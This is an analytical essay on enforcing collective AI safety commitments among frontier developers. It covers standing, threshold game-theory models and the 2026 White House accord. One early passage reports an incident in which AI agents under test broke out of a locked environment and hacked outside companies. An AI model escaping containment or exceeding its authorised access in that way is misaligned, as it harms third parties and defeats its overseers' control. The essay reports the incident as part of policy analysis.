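# Enforcing shared AI safety commitments: who can demand compliance, and on whose behalf

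## What a collective safety commitment is and what enforcing one means

A collective safety commitment is a safety promise that several AI developers make, either as separate matching promises or as one agreement. Developers here are companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. The promises cover matters such as safeguards against misuse, outside inspection of a company's safety work, and how fast the company builds more powerful systems. Some promises do good even if only one company keeps them. Others protect people only if enough companies keep them, and these are hard to enforce because a company that complies may achieve nothing if too few others do, and a single company's breach may undo what the rest have achieved.

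The problem became public in 2026, when the leaders of rival developers said that AI development should slow but that none of them could slow down alone. At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed. Hassabis thought he would favour a pause if every company and country joined in. Both insisted that they could not act alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz (2026) reported.

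In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if needed, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They turned to government because, they wrote, every company and every country faces "intense competitive pressure" against holding back on its own (text reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

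The leaders' claim that they "cannot afford to" slow down is open to argument. In theory the companies could slow down whenever they liked, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They are under pressure from competition with one another, a White House that wants to stay ahead of China, and, for Anthropic and OpenAI, the prospect of record stock-market listings. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had broken out of a locked environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That pause does not refute the leaders' claim, because a short stop after an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than a lasting slowdown. But not everyone in the industry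 accepted the claim. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some tech leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

### Why one company's restraint may protect nobody

Slowing down alone might ruin a company and still benefit everyone else. More troublingly, the company might harm itself and benefit no one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, argues that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while the others keep training and releasing systems without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic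 added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to plan for.

Suppose five developers each have a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Four of them install filters that block such requests and the fifth does not. A would-be attacker uses the fifth model, so the public is about as exposed as before, although four companies have paid for filters. The threshold for a benefit is the smallest number of developers that must comply for it to exist, and in this case it is all five.

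Other measures work whatever a company's rivals do. For example, a company that stops thieves from copying its own model has prevented that theft. Altman made a related point in September, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Anthropic's argument also holds only if the company that pauses is more careful than those that would overtake it, and every company has an interest in believing that about itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but also observed that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

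A single company may be unable to carry out some safety measures even if it is willing to pay for them. Anthropic (2026) gave this as a reason for rewriting its policy in February. It had introduced one tier of safeguards alone at reasonable expense, but feared that the higher tiers might be impossible without collective action. Its example was a security standard from a RAND report for stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND's researchers judged that standard "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

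### Four forms of promise

A *unilateral* commitment is one that a developer makes regardless of what other developers do. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company so that they could check whether it followed its safety practices. He distinguished this from shared safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which he thought would need coordination across the industry.

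A company that makes a unilateral promise can also take it back. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy matched levels of AI capability with the safety and security measures needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped the pause pledge, partly because, as one executive put it, unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

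*Parallel* commitments are matching promises that developers make separately, without owing them to one another. Altman made a parallel commitment to Anthropic's when he called the evaluator plan a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit. If OpenAI later dismissed its evaluators, Anthropic could not complain that OpenAI had broken a promise to it, and Anthropic's own promise would still stand. The White House accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also a set of parallel commitments despite the word "joint", because each company undertakes to run its own controls, hire its own auditor and set up its own board committee.

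In a *mutual* commitment, developers make promises to each other. Developer A promises developer B that it will not train a model above a certain size before an agreed date, and B promises A the same. Each gives something up in return for the other's restraint, so each has a reason to object if the other cheats. Amodei described this kind of agreement at Davos when discussing an international slowdown, which he doubted anyone could achieve. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he said an agreement "where they slow down and we slow down" would be very hard to make enforceable.

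A *conditional* commitment takes effect only if others act in a certain way. Anthropic's current policy includes what the company calls "competitor-contingent commitments". It has drawn up a list of recommendations for the whole industry and undertakes to stay in line with them in scenarios where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. (Its first policy, from 2023, was conditional in another sense: the trigger was how capable Anthropic's own models had become, and rivals' conduct did not come into it.)

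Anthropic promises much less unconditionally than it would do if other developers did the same. For AI systems that can automate the work of large research teams, its own plan consists of ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its development work, systematic testing and published risk reports. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that each developer make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. The duty would also depend on how many companies it covered, because Anthropic would not require developers inside a credible industry-wide regime to guard their models against one another.

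If the company that made a conditional promise also decides whether the condition has been met, it can find reasons to doubt that it has and so avoid acting. And if two developers each promise to act once the other has acted, both can do nothing without breaking their promises.

### Five questions about enforcement

People use "enforcement" for anything from a court order to a critical newspaper article. It helps to break the word into five questions.

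1. *Who owes the duty?* There has to be a duty before anyone can breach it. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it describes them as public goals and denies that they are "hard commitments", so a missed goal breaks no promise. With several developers there is a further uncertainty: each may answer only for its own conduct, or all of them may answer for the result.
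2. *To whom does the developer owe it?* The answer could be the other developers, a government, the people at risk, or nobody in particular.
3. *Who may demand performance?* This is the matter of standing.
4. *For whose benefit does the duty exist?* For most safety promises it is people outside the companies, including many who never use the product.
5. *What remedy follows a breach?* A court might order the company to perform or to pay compensation, a regulator might fine it or stop a release, and an auditor might publish a finding. The other developers might also be free to drop their own promises, which would punish the offender and could strip the public of whatever protection remained.

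Only some of these questions have clear answers in the case of Anthropic's promise about evaluators. Anthropic owes the duty, and the public is meant to benefit. Amodei addressed the promise to the world at large and called on governments to require the same of other companies. As he described it, the evaluators' role is to verify that the company keeps to its practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess the models. Being able to discover and report a breach does not by itself give them the power to make the company correct it.

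The form of a promise partly determines who can demand compliance and on whose behalf. It also determines how one developer's breach affects the other developers' duties.

| Form | To whom the developer owes the duty | Effect of a rival's breach on that duty |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | No other developer | None |
| Parallel | No other developer | None, even if the safety benefit disappears |
| Mutual | The other developers | Gives them a complaint, and may release them |
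| Conditional | Depends on the wording | May mean that the duty never starts, or that it ends |

### Standing

Standing is a particular party's recognised right to demand performance or bring a claim. If a tenant stops paying rent, the landlord can sue but the neighbours can't, even if they know for certain that the rent is unpaid. A party needs standing to get a hearing on even an obvious breach, and can still lose for lack of proof. Standing can also exist outside the courts. For example, an agreement between companies could give each signatory the right to call for an audit of another, and a statute could give a regulator the right to open an inquiry.

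The person who benefits from a promise can often enforce it, but the law sometimes gives that right to someone else, and sometimes gives it to a beneficiary who was not party to the agreement. When a donor leaves money in trust to feed the poor of a town, the poor benefit, but in common-law countries they usually cannot sue the trustees for misusing it. A public official, such as the attorney general, ordinarily does that. In life insurance, the policyholder and the insurer make the contract, and after the policyholder's death the person the policyholder chose can claim the money without having signed anything. Lawyers call such a person a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone outside a contract whom the parties meant to benefit and who may therefore enforce it.

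A shared promise among AI developers could follow either pattern. It might protect almost everyone, though hardly any of those people are parties to it. Under a mutual commitment, a rival company could hold the claim to compliance even though the public receives the benefit. Under parallel commitments, millions of people might benefit without anyone holding a claim.

### Five views on who should enforce

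Karpf put the question bluntly in September: "Should the AI industry be permitted to police and regulate itself?" On the day of the White House accord President Trump described self-policing in two different ways. The companies understood that they "have to self-police", he told reporters, in the account that Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, gave of the meeting. He also said that they were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported. Those are separate arrangements with separate claimants, and they account for the first two of the five main views:

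- Each company should answer only for itself, through its own controls, auditors and board, and no rival should have a claim on it.
- The developers should enforce the agreement against one another, because each has accepted a limit in return for the others' accepting it too.
- A public authority should enforce safety duties on every developer, including those that promised nothing, as under the legislation that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined.
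- Outsiders whom the commitment protects should be able to claim in their own right when a developer breaks it.
- The agreement should enforce itself, through terms that make compliance worth each developer's while, so that nobody has to bring a claim.

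## When a safety benefit needs a minimum number of complying developers

*Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) studies a standard economic model of goods that exist only if enough people contribute. Each member of a group decides whether to make a fixed contribution. If enough of them do, everyone gets the good, including those who gave nothing.

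Applied to AI, the model has n developers, who choose at the same time whether to comply. A developer that complies gives up c, which it can't recover if the effort fails. If the number of developers that comply reaches the threshold k, every developer, compliant or not, receives a benefit b, which is larger than c.

The benefit b includes only what safety is worth to a developer, such as the value of avoiding a disaster that would shut the industry down. The public's benefit may be far larger, but the developer doesn't take it into account, so a company can gain from a breach that does terrible harm to everyone else.

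### Five developers and a threshold of four

Suppose n = 5, k = 4, b = 10 and c = 3. If nobody complies, no developer has a reason to start, because a lone complier would lose 3 and gain nothing. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

Exactly four developers complying is also an equilibrium. Each of the four gets 10 − 3 = 7 and is pivotal, because if it left, only three would remain, the benefit would disappear, and its payoff would fall from 7 to zero. The fifth developer free-rides and gets 10. Joining would lower its payoff to 7 without increasing the benefit. There are five versions of this equilibrium, one for each developer that might stay out.

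All five developers complying is not an equilibrium, because the benefit needs only four and any one of them can gain 3 by leaving. But if two leave for this reason, the benefit is lost. If three leave, the benefit would still have been lost had any one of them stayed, so it is hard to say whose breach caused the failure.

So far each developer has known what the others would do. Suppose instead that each complies with probability p and nobody knows in advance who will. Complying costs c for certain. It earns b only if the developer turns out to be pivotal, which happens when exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 developers comply. A developer is indifferent between complying and not complying when the cost equals the benefit multiplied by the chance of being pivotal:

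c = b × C(n−1, k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1−p)^(n−k)

C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 developers from n − 1. In the example, there are four ways to choose three complying developers from the other four, so the equation becomes 3 = 40p³(1 − p). Its two solutions are p ≈ 0.55, where at least four developers comply about 26% of the time, and p ≈ 0.90, where at least four comply about 91% of the time.

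Nöldeke and Peña (2020) note in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* that only the higher solution is stable in games of this type. Between 0.55 and 0.90, the chance of being pivotal is above 30%, so developers gain on balance by complying and more of them do. Below 0.55 the chance is too low, and compliance falls to zero. The lower solution is therefore a tipping point. Five developers with identical interests could end up at 91% or at zero, depending on how much they trusted one another at the start.

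The equation has no solution if complying costs more than about 4.2, because even the highest possible chance of being pivotal (about 42%) is too small to justify that cost. Four developers that knew they were pivotal would still comply at any cost below 10, so developers gain a good deal from knowing who is relying on them.

Nöldeke and Peña prove that, with the threshold fixed, the chance of success in the best equilibrium of this kind falls as the group grows. In the example, adding a sixth developer while still requiring four compliers lowers that chance from 91% to about 76%, because each developer has more reason to think that others will comply.

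### When breaking the promise pays

The example above is an assurance problem, in which developers will comply if they are confident that enough others will. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios described the labs' position in July. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by breaking a promise whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all kept it. In the example, a pivotal developer does best by complying.

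A developer may gain privately by breaking a commitment while others keep it, for example by winning customers with a model it trained while its rivals held back. This race gain, r, can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. A pivotal developer that breaks its promise loses b, saves c and gains r, so it keeps the promise only if r is less than b − c, which is 7 in the example. The table shows one developer's payoffs without a race gain and with a race gain of 9, assuming the gain is the same no matter how many others comply, as long as at least one does.

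| Other developers complying | Payoff from complying | Payoff from breaking, r = 0 | Payoff from breaking, r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 (the developer is pivotal) | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 19 |

With r = 9, a developer does better in every row by breaking the commitment. All five break it and get 0, when they could each have had 7.

How much enforcement the commitment needs depends on r, the race gain. If r is 2, a pivotal developer gets 7 by complying and 2 by breaking the commitment, so it will comply without a threat if it has good reason to believe that three others will. Published inspections might be enough to give it that reason. If r is 9, better information about rivals doesn't help, because a developer that is sure three others will comply still gains by breaking the commitment. The penalty for a breach then has to exceed 2, the difference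 between 9 and 7, or 4 if only half of all breaches come to light. Holding all five developers to the commitment takes a penalty of more than 12, because a developer that isn't needed to reach the minimum saves 3 and gains 9 by leaving, and loses nothing.

A penalty just above 2 would not guarantee compliance either, because it would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance problem, in which nobody complying is still an equilibrium. But others have strong reasons to want the penalty. When a pivotal developer breaks its promise, it gains 2 and the other four lose 10 each, a total of 40 before counting any loss to the public.

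Real developers also differ in how much they gain from racing. Suppose four of them have a race gain of 2 and the fifth has a race gain of 9. If the threshold is four, the first four can protect everyone and let the fifth free-ride, but if it is five, someone has to restrain the developer most tempted to cheat.

### Which game are AI developers playing?

Researchers disagree about this largely because they assume different payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which examines AI safety risks through game theory, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, an assurance game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together and each is willing to join if the others do.

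Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves that two conditions are enough to trap a group in an outcome all its members would like to escape: each member does better by defecting whatever the others do, and all prefer universal restraint to universal defection. Dasdan argues that AI development has this structure when its payoffs meet these conditions, and uses an index described as heuristic to rate AI governance as a worse case than climate change or nuclear weapons. The proof is solid, but it doesn't show whether a developer that breaks a safety promise gains more than it loses.

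*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes those payoffs. It describes the prisoner's dilemma used to argue for racing to artificial general intelligence, then argues that racing increases several risks, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they appear, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how the same two firms could face either problem. In its model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

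Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and find two cut-offs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace together.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, so both outcomes are possible. Two firms that start level and pace together each earn 0.4 per unit of their initial profit flow, against 0.3448 if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then races again once the rival has caught up, earns only 0.3396. The leader loses about 1.5% by trying restraint alone, and that is enough to make it race. (The model counts only the firms' lost profits.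 If they also cared about harm to society, pacing would be easier to sustain.)

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its internal models until release can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of hazard, pacing survives only when that delay is short enough. In the five-developer example, secrecy would increase the race gain. Pacing also depends on the starting point, since in their model a leader that is already far ahead of safety races forever.

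Developers are better off all being safe only if the danger outweighs what they gain from speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates this with a game. In any single round, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect to earn 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the accumulated risk of disaster. Safety is therefore the better joint outcome once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%, although players are still tempted to be unsafe in every round.

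In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled rival states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. If losing control would be harmful enough, both pause. If the harm would be too small, both race, and racing is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, they may face a problem of trust, or the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. This last case matters for companies too, because under a shared commitment, a developer that is behind may gain the most by racing.

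Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of researchers. They point out that states act on the danger they perceive, and cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that this perception is growing. But polls are weak evidence of what a company's board believes it would lose.

### Other shapes of benefit

*A weakest-link benefit* exists only if everyone complies, so k = n. Nöldeke and Peña identify this case with the assurance problem in economics. If the threshold in the example rises to five, every complier is pivotal and nobody can free-ride. The commitment is also more fragile, because a developer will comply only if it sees more than a 30% chance that all four others will. To see that chance, it must think each of them is at least 74% likely to comply.

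*A gradual benefit* grows with every developer that complies. Suppose each complier adds 2 to everyone's benefit, so that five compliers still produce 10. A developer that complies now gives up 3 and gets back 2. Nobody complies, although each of the five would net 7 if they all did. This is a prisoner's dilemma even without a race gain. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods*, which extends Palfrey and Rosenthal's model, analyses benefits that rise by less with each extra participant. If the first complier added 4 and each later one less than 3, one developer would comply and the rest would free-ride on it. An advantage of a gradual benefit is that everyone loses only a little of the protection after a single breach.

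An unknown threshold can have the same effect as a gradual benefit. Suppose the developers think the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five. Each additional developer that complies then raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. That is worth only 2 to a developer, which is too little to make complying worthwhile, so again nobody complies.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, reached this result for countries cutting emissions. If countries know where the threshold for catastrophe lies and would lose enough by crossing it, a treaty only has to coordinate them, and in effect "nature herself enforces" it. If they are unsure where the threshold lies, the expected damage falls smoothly with each cut, no country's effort is decisive, and coordination usually collapses. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not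 have this effect. Barrett concluded that fear of an uncertain threshold makes cooperation more necessary but not more likely. Laboratory experiments have since tested this prediction.

A little uncertainty about the threshold can increase compliance. Suppose the developers know that the threshold is three, four or five, with equal probability. Each complier beyond the second is then worth 3.3 to a developer that gives up 3 by complying, so all five complying becomes an equilibrium, whereas a known threshold of four would have left one free-rider. If b were 8 instead of 10, each step would be worth only 2.7 and nobody would comply. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, proves more generally that, for many kinds of uncertainty, more of it raises contributions when the good is valuable enough and lowers them when it is not. *Private provision of a discrete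 public good with uncertain cost*, however, finds that enough uncertainty always leads to too little being provided or to other failures of the usual result, and that for some distributions even the slightest uncertainty has this effect.

In every case, a developer breaks its promise if c + r is greater than the benefit it would lose by breaking it. To prevent this, the penalty has to be at least as large as the difference.

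| Shape of benefit | What a developer loses by leaving | Penalty needed, r = 0 | Penalty needed, r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of four, four complying | 10 | None | More than 2 |
| Weakest link, five complying | 10 | None | More than 2 |
| Threshold of three, four or five, five complying | 3.3 | None | More than 8.7 |
| Gradual, or a threshold anywhere from one to five | 2 | More than 1 | More than 10 |

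### Which AI measures have which shape

Screening for biological misuse looks most like a weakest-link benefit, as in the earlier example of one developer without a filter. But filters on the most popular models may stop careless or impulsive users who would never look for another model, and that protection grows gradually as more developers comply. Anthropic promises to maintain its own filters against known biological weapons whatever its rivals do. For Anthropic at least, the private reasons to comply seem to outweigh the burden.

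Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives two different accounts of how the benefit of some of its safety measures depends on compliance. It says their social value is much lower if developers do not apply them broadly, which suggests that the benefit grows gradually as more developers comply. It also says they protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", which makes the benefit depend on the weakest link, the least protective developer. The framework also lets Google consider other public models when deciding whether a release is acceptable. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but it means one developer's breach can weaken the case for everyone else to comply, as in the threshold game when the number of compliers falls to three.

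The benefit of securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, depends only partly on how many developers comply. Google DeepMind (2025) called weight security a "collective-action problem" because one company's precautions are worth much less if others do not take them. A thief who wants a model of a certain ability needs only one copy, so when several developers have equally capable models, protection is only as strong as the least secure developer's. If one model is far more dangerous than the rest, however, most of the benefit comes from protecting that model, and the number of complying developers is a misleading measure of safety.

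The number of developers that must comply to slow capability growth depends on who is near the frontier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the more advanced of the two firms, so both have to hold back. But a developer with a long lead can slow down alone until the others catch up, so only one developer needs to comply while the lead lasts. One of Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments is to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in this situation.

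### Developers outside the agreement

A developer outside the agreement can prevent its members from reaching the threshold. Suppose the five developers all install biological filters, but a sixth, equally capable developer hasn't signed the agreement and doesn't install them. The benefit now requires all six to comply, so the five have spent 15 between them for no protection. No penalty they could impose on one another would change that, so they need some way to influence the sixth.

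If the outsider is behind, the threshold among the five may stay the same, but the benefit lasts only until the outsider catches up. If this reduces b from 10 to 5, a pivotal developer gets only 2 from complying, so it will break its promise for any race gain above 2, rather than above 7. A lagging outsider can therefore turn an assurance problem into a prisoner's dilemma without releasing anything dangerous.

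People who disagree about whether Chinese developers could catch up also disagree about whether American companies could slow down by themselves. *America First*, an August 2026 commentary, says that only one country can produce a frontier model, and that the case for global coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States. If that is unlikely, an agreement among American developers could include enough developers to produce the safety benefit. That depends on how long the best developer outside the agreement would need to catch up, and slowing down would shorten that time.

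### Does AI risk have a threshold at all?

Many harms from AI do not appear or disappear when a particular number of developers comply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes risks ranging from harm to individuals, with more than 1,000 incidents on record, to the permanent loss of humanity's future. Some would be sudden, while others would accumulate, such as people's growing dependence on AI or the gradual loss of a shared sense of what is true. Any exact threshold for preventing these harms, such as four careful companies rather than three, would be arbitrary.

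The threshold model can still apply when the threshold isn't perfectly sharp, provided one developer's compliance raises the chance of success enough. In the example, a developer with no race gain complies if its own effort raises that chance by more than 30 percentage points. With a race gain of 5, the increase must exceed 80 points, and with a race gain of 9, even raising the chance from zero to 100% is not enough. When the race gain is small, a steep but gradual rise in the chance of success can therefore lead developers to comply, as a sharp threshold would.

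One measure can also produce both kinds of benefit. In Barrett's model, countries benefit steadily from every cut in emissions and suffer a separate, large loss if their total cuts fall short of the threshold. Biological filters could work similarly. Casual misuse would fall with each developer that adopted them, but the filters would deny determined attackers a capable model only if every developer of such models used them.

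The objection still applies to harms that accumulate without a threshold. No single developer's compliance determines whether they are prevented, so a commitment to reduce them needs penalties even among developers that trust one another completely. Anyone who proposes to rely on trust alone has to show that the safety benefit depends on a few identifiable companies.

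## The view that each company should answer only for itself

Some people think that each developer should make its own safety promises, run its own checks and hire its own auditor, and that no rival should be able to demand anything of it. The White House accord puts this view into practice. The Trump administration and the six companies that signed the accord are its main supporters. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but found that it left other questions about governing AI unanswered.

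### The case for separate promises

Companies can make separate promises quickly. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the accord began as a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and six companies signed it the following week (Stan, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026). Congress was at an impasse, and Johnson said that technical progress had already "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments* (2023) also cited speed in discussing an earlier set of White House commitments, under President Biden. It argued that governments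 and companies can write and refine voluntary promises much faster than laws.

Separate promises also leave each company free to choose its methods. A developer that lets anyone download its models needs different safeguards from one that runs them only on its own servers. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, and that innovation includes better safety methods. The people who know most about a model usually work for the company that built it. Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because of their complexity. (He can't have thought it impossible, since the accord he signed calls for outside auditors.)

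Separate promises also avoid the appearance of a cartel. If Google promised Meta that it would delay a model, two competitors would be agreeing to limit what they sell. If Google instead promised to hire an auditor, it would restrict nobody's output and give no rival a say in its plans.

It also makes responsibility clearer. When several developers break a shared commitment, each may be able to blame the others, but a company that promised only to run its own controls has no such excuse.

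Finally, supporters want to avoid writing a law before anyone knows what it should require. In a *Washington Examiner* commentary that predates the accord, Londoño warned against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology". Legislation could still follow. The companies wrote in the accord that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, so their promises could serve as a trial. Londoño (2026) writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that Cato would accept a federal law if it replaced state laws with a single standard.

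### What the six companies promised

Trump published the accord as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The companies declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). They then set out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised:

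1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. *Internal checks.* A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. *An external audit.* An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
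4. *Board oversight.* An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but Stan reported that neither company signed. All six companies that signed are American, so the accord covers no Chinese developer.

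Johnson told reporters, including Scribner and colleagues, that the accord was a statement of principles, with voluntary commitments, that "sets forth expectations". That description is more accurate than Trump's. He called the accord "morally binding" and, in remarks that appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), "almost like a constitution", but a constitution normally establishes who can enforce its rules, and the accord does not.

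The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December, the White House published dates that the six companies had agreed with the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

| What each company undertook to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
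| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company could meet all of these deadlines without a completed audit, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Since the standards are internal, two companies could meet the deadline for them with very different rules. A company that aimed to hold a board meeting in January but didn't would also have kept its word.

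### Who could complain about a missed date?

Suppose Meta has not hired an auditor by 31 December. Meta alone has broken its promise, because each company is responsible only for its own controls. It is harder to say to whom Meta owed that duty. The companies wrote that safe development should build trust with customers and the public, which identifies who should benefit but doesn't give them a right to demand anything.

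The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, sets no penalties, and gives the administration no power to fine Meta or stop a release. Trump's signature might still suggest that Meta owed its promise to the government, and the task force could certainly ask Meta for an explanation because it negotiated the dates. The administration could also criticise Meta in public or invite Zuckerberg to another meeting.

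Google would have even less reason to complain, because it did not agree to hire an auditor in exchange for Meta's hiring one. The companies' one joint commitment was to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so Google could fairly object if Meta stopped attending. But a commitment to meet doesn't give Google a claim over how Meta runs its controls.

The independent committee on Meta's own board is best placed to demand an auditor, since its job is to make sure the company fixes problems. But directors ordinarily owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and the public cannot instruct them. The company could also miss its deadline for an auditor a month before the committee was due to meet.

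### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is looser than the accord. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026, along with six countries, including France and Canada. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. A missed deadline would be easy to identify, but to show that a company had broken its promise about testing, a critic would first have to show that testing was appropriate. The promise of alerts does go further than the accord, because it would give others information they could use to protect themselves.

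OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that followed a meeting with King Charles III. Developers are therefore making overlapping promises in different combinations, which makes it difficult for any of them to work out what a particular rival has promised.

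### How reputation, customers and the threat of law could enforce a promise

Trump's explanation of what would keep the companies honest was that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". On this view, a company caught breaking a public promise loses customers, investors or employees. If it expects to lose more this way than it would gain by cheating, it keeps the promise and nobody has to sue.

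However, Trump's version punishes accidents, and many breaches don't cause one. In the five-developer example, a penalty just above 2 deters a pivotal developer with a race gain of 9 if every breach becomes public. But if the public learns of a breach only when it causes an accident, and one breach in ten does, the damage to the developer's reputation has to exceed 20 to deter it, which is twice what the safety benefit is worth to the developer.

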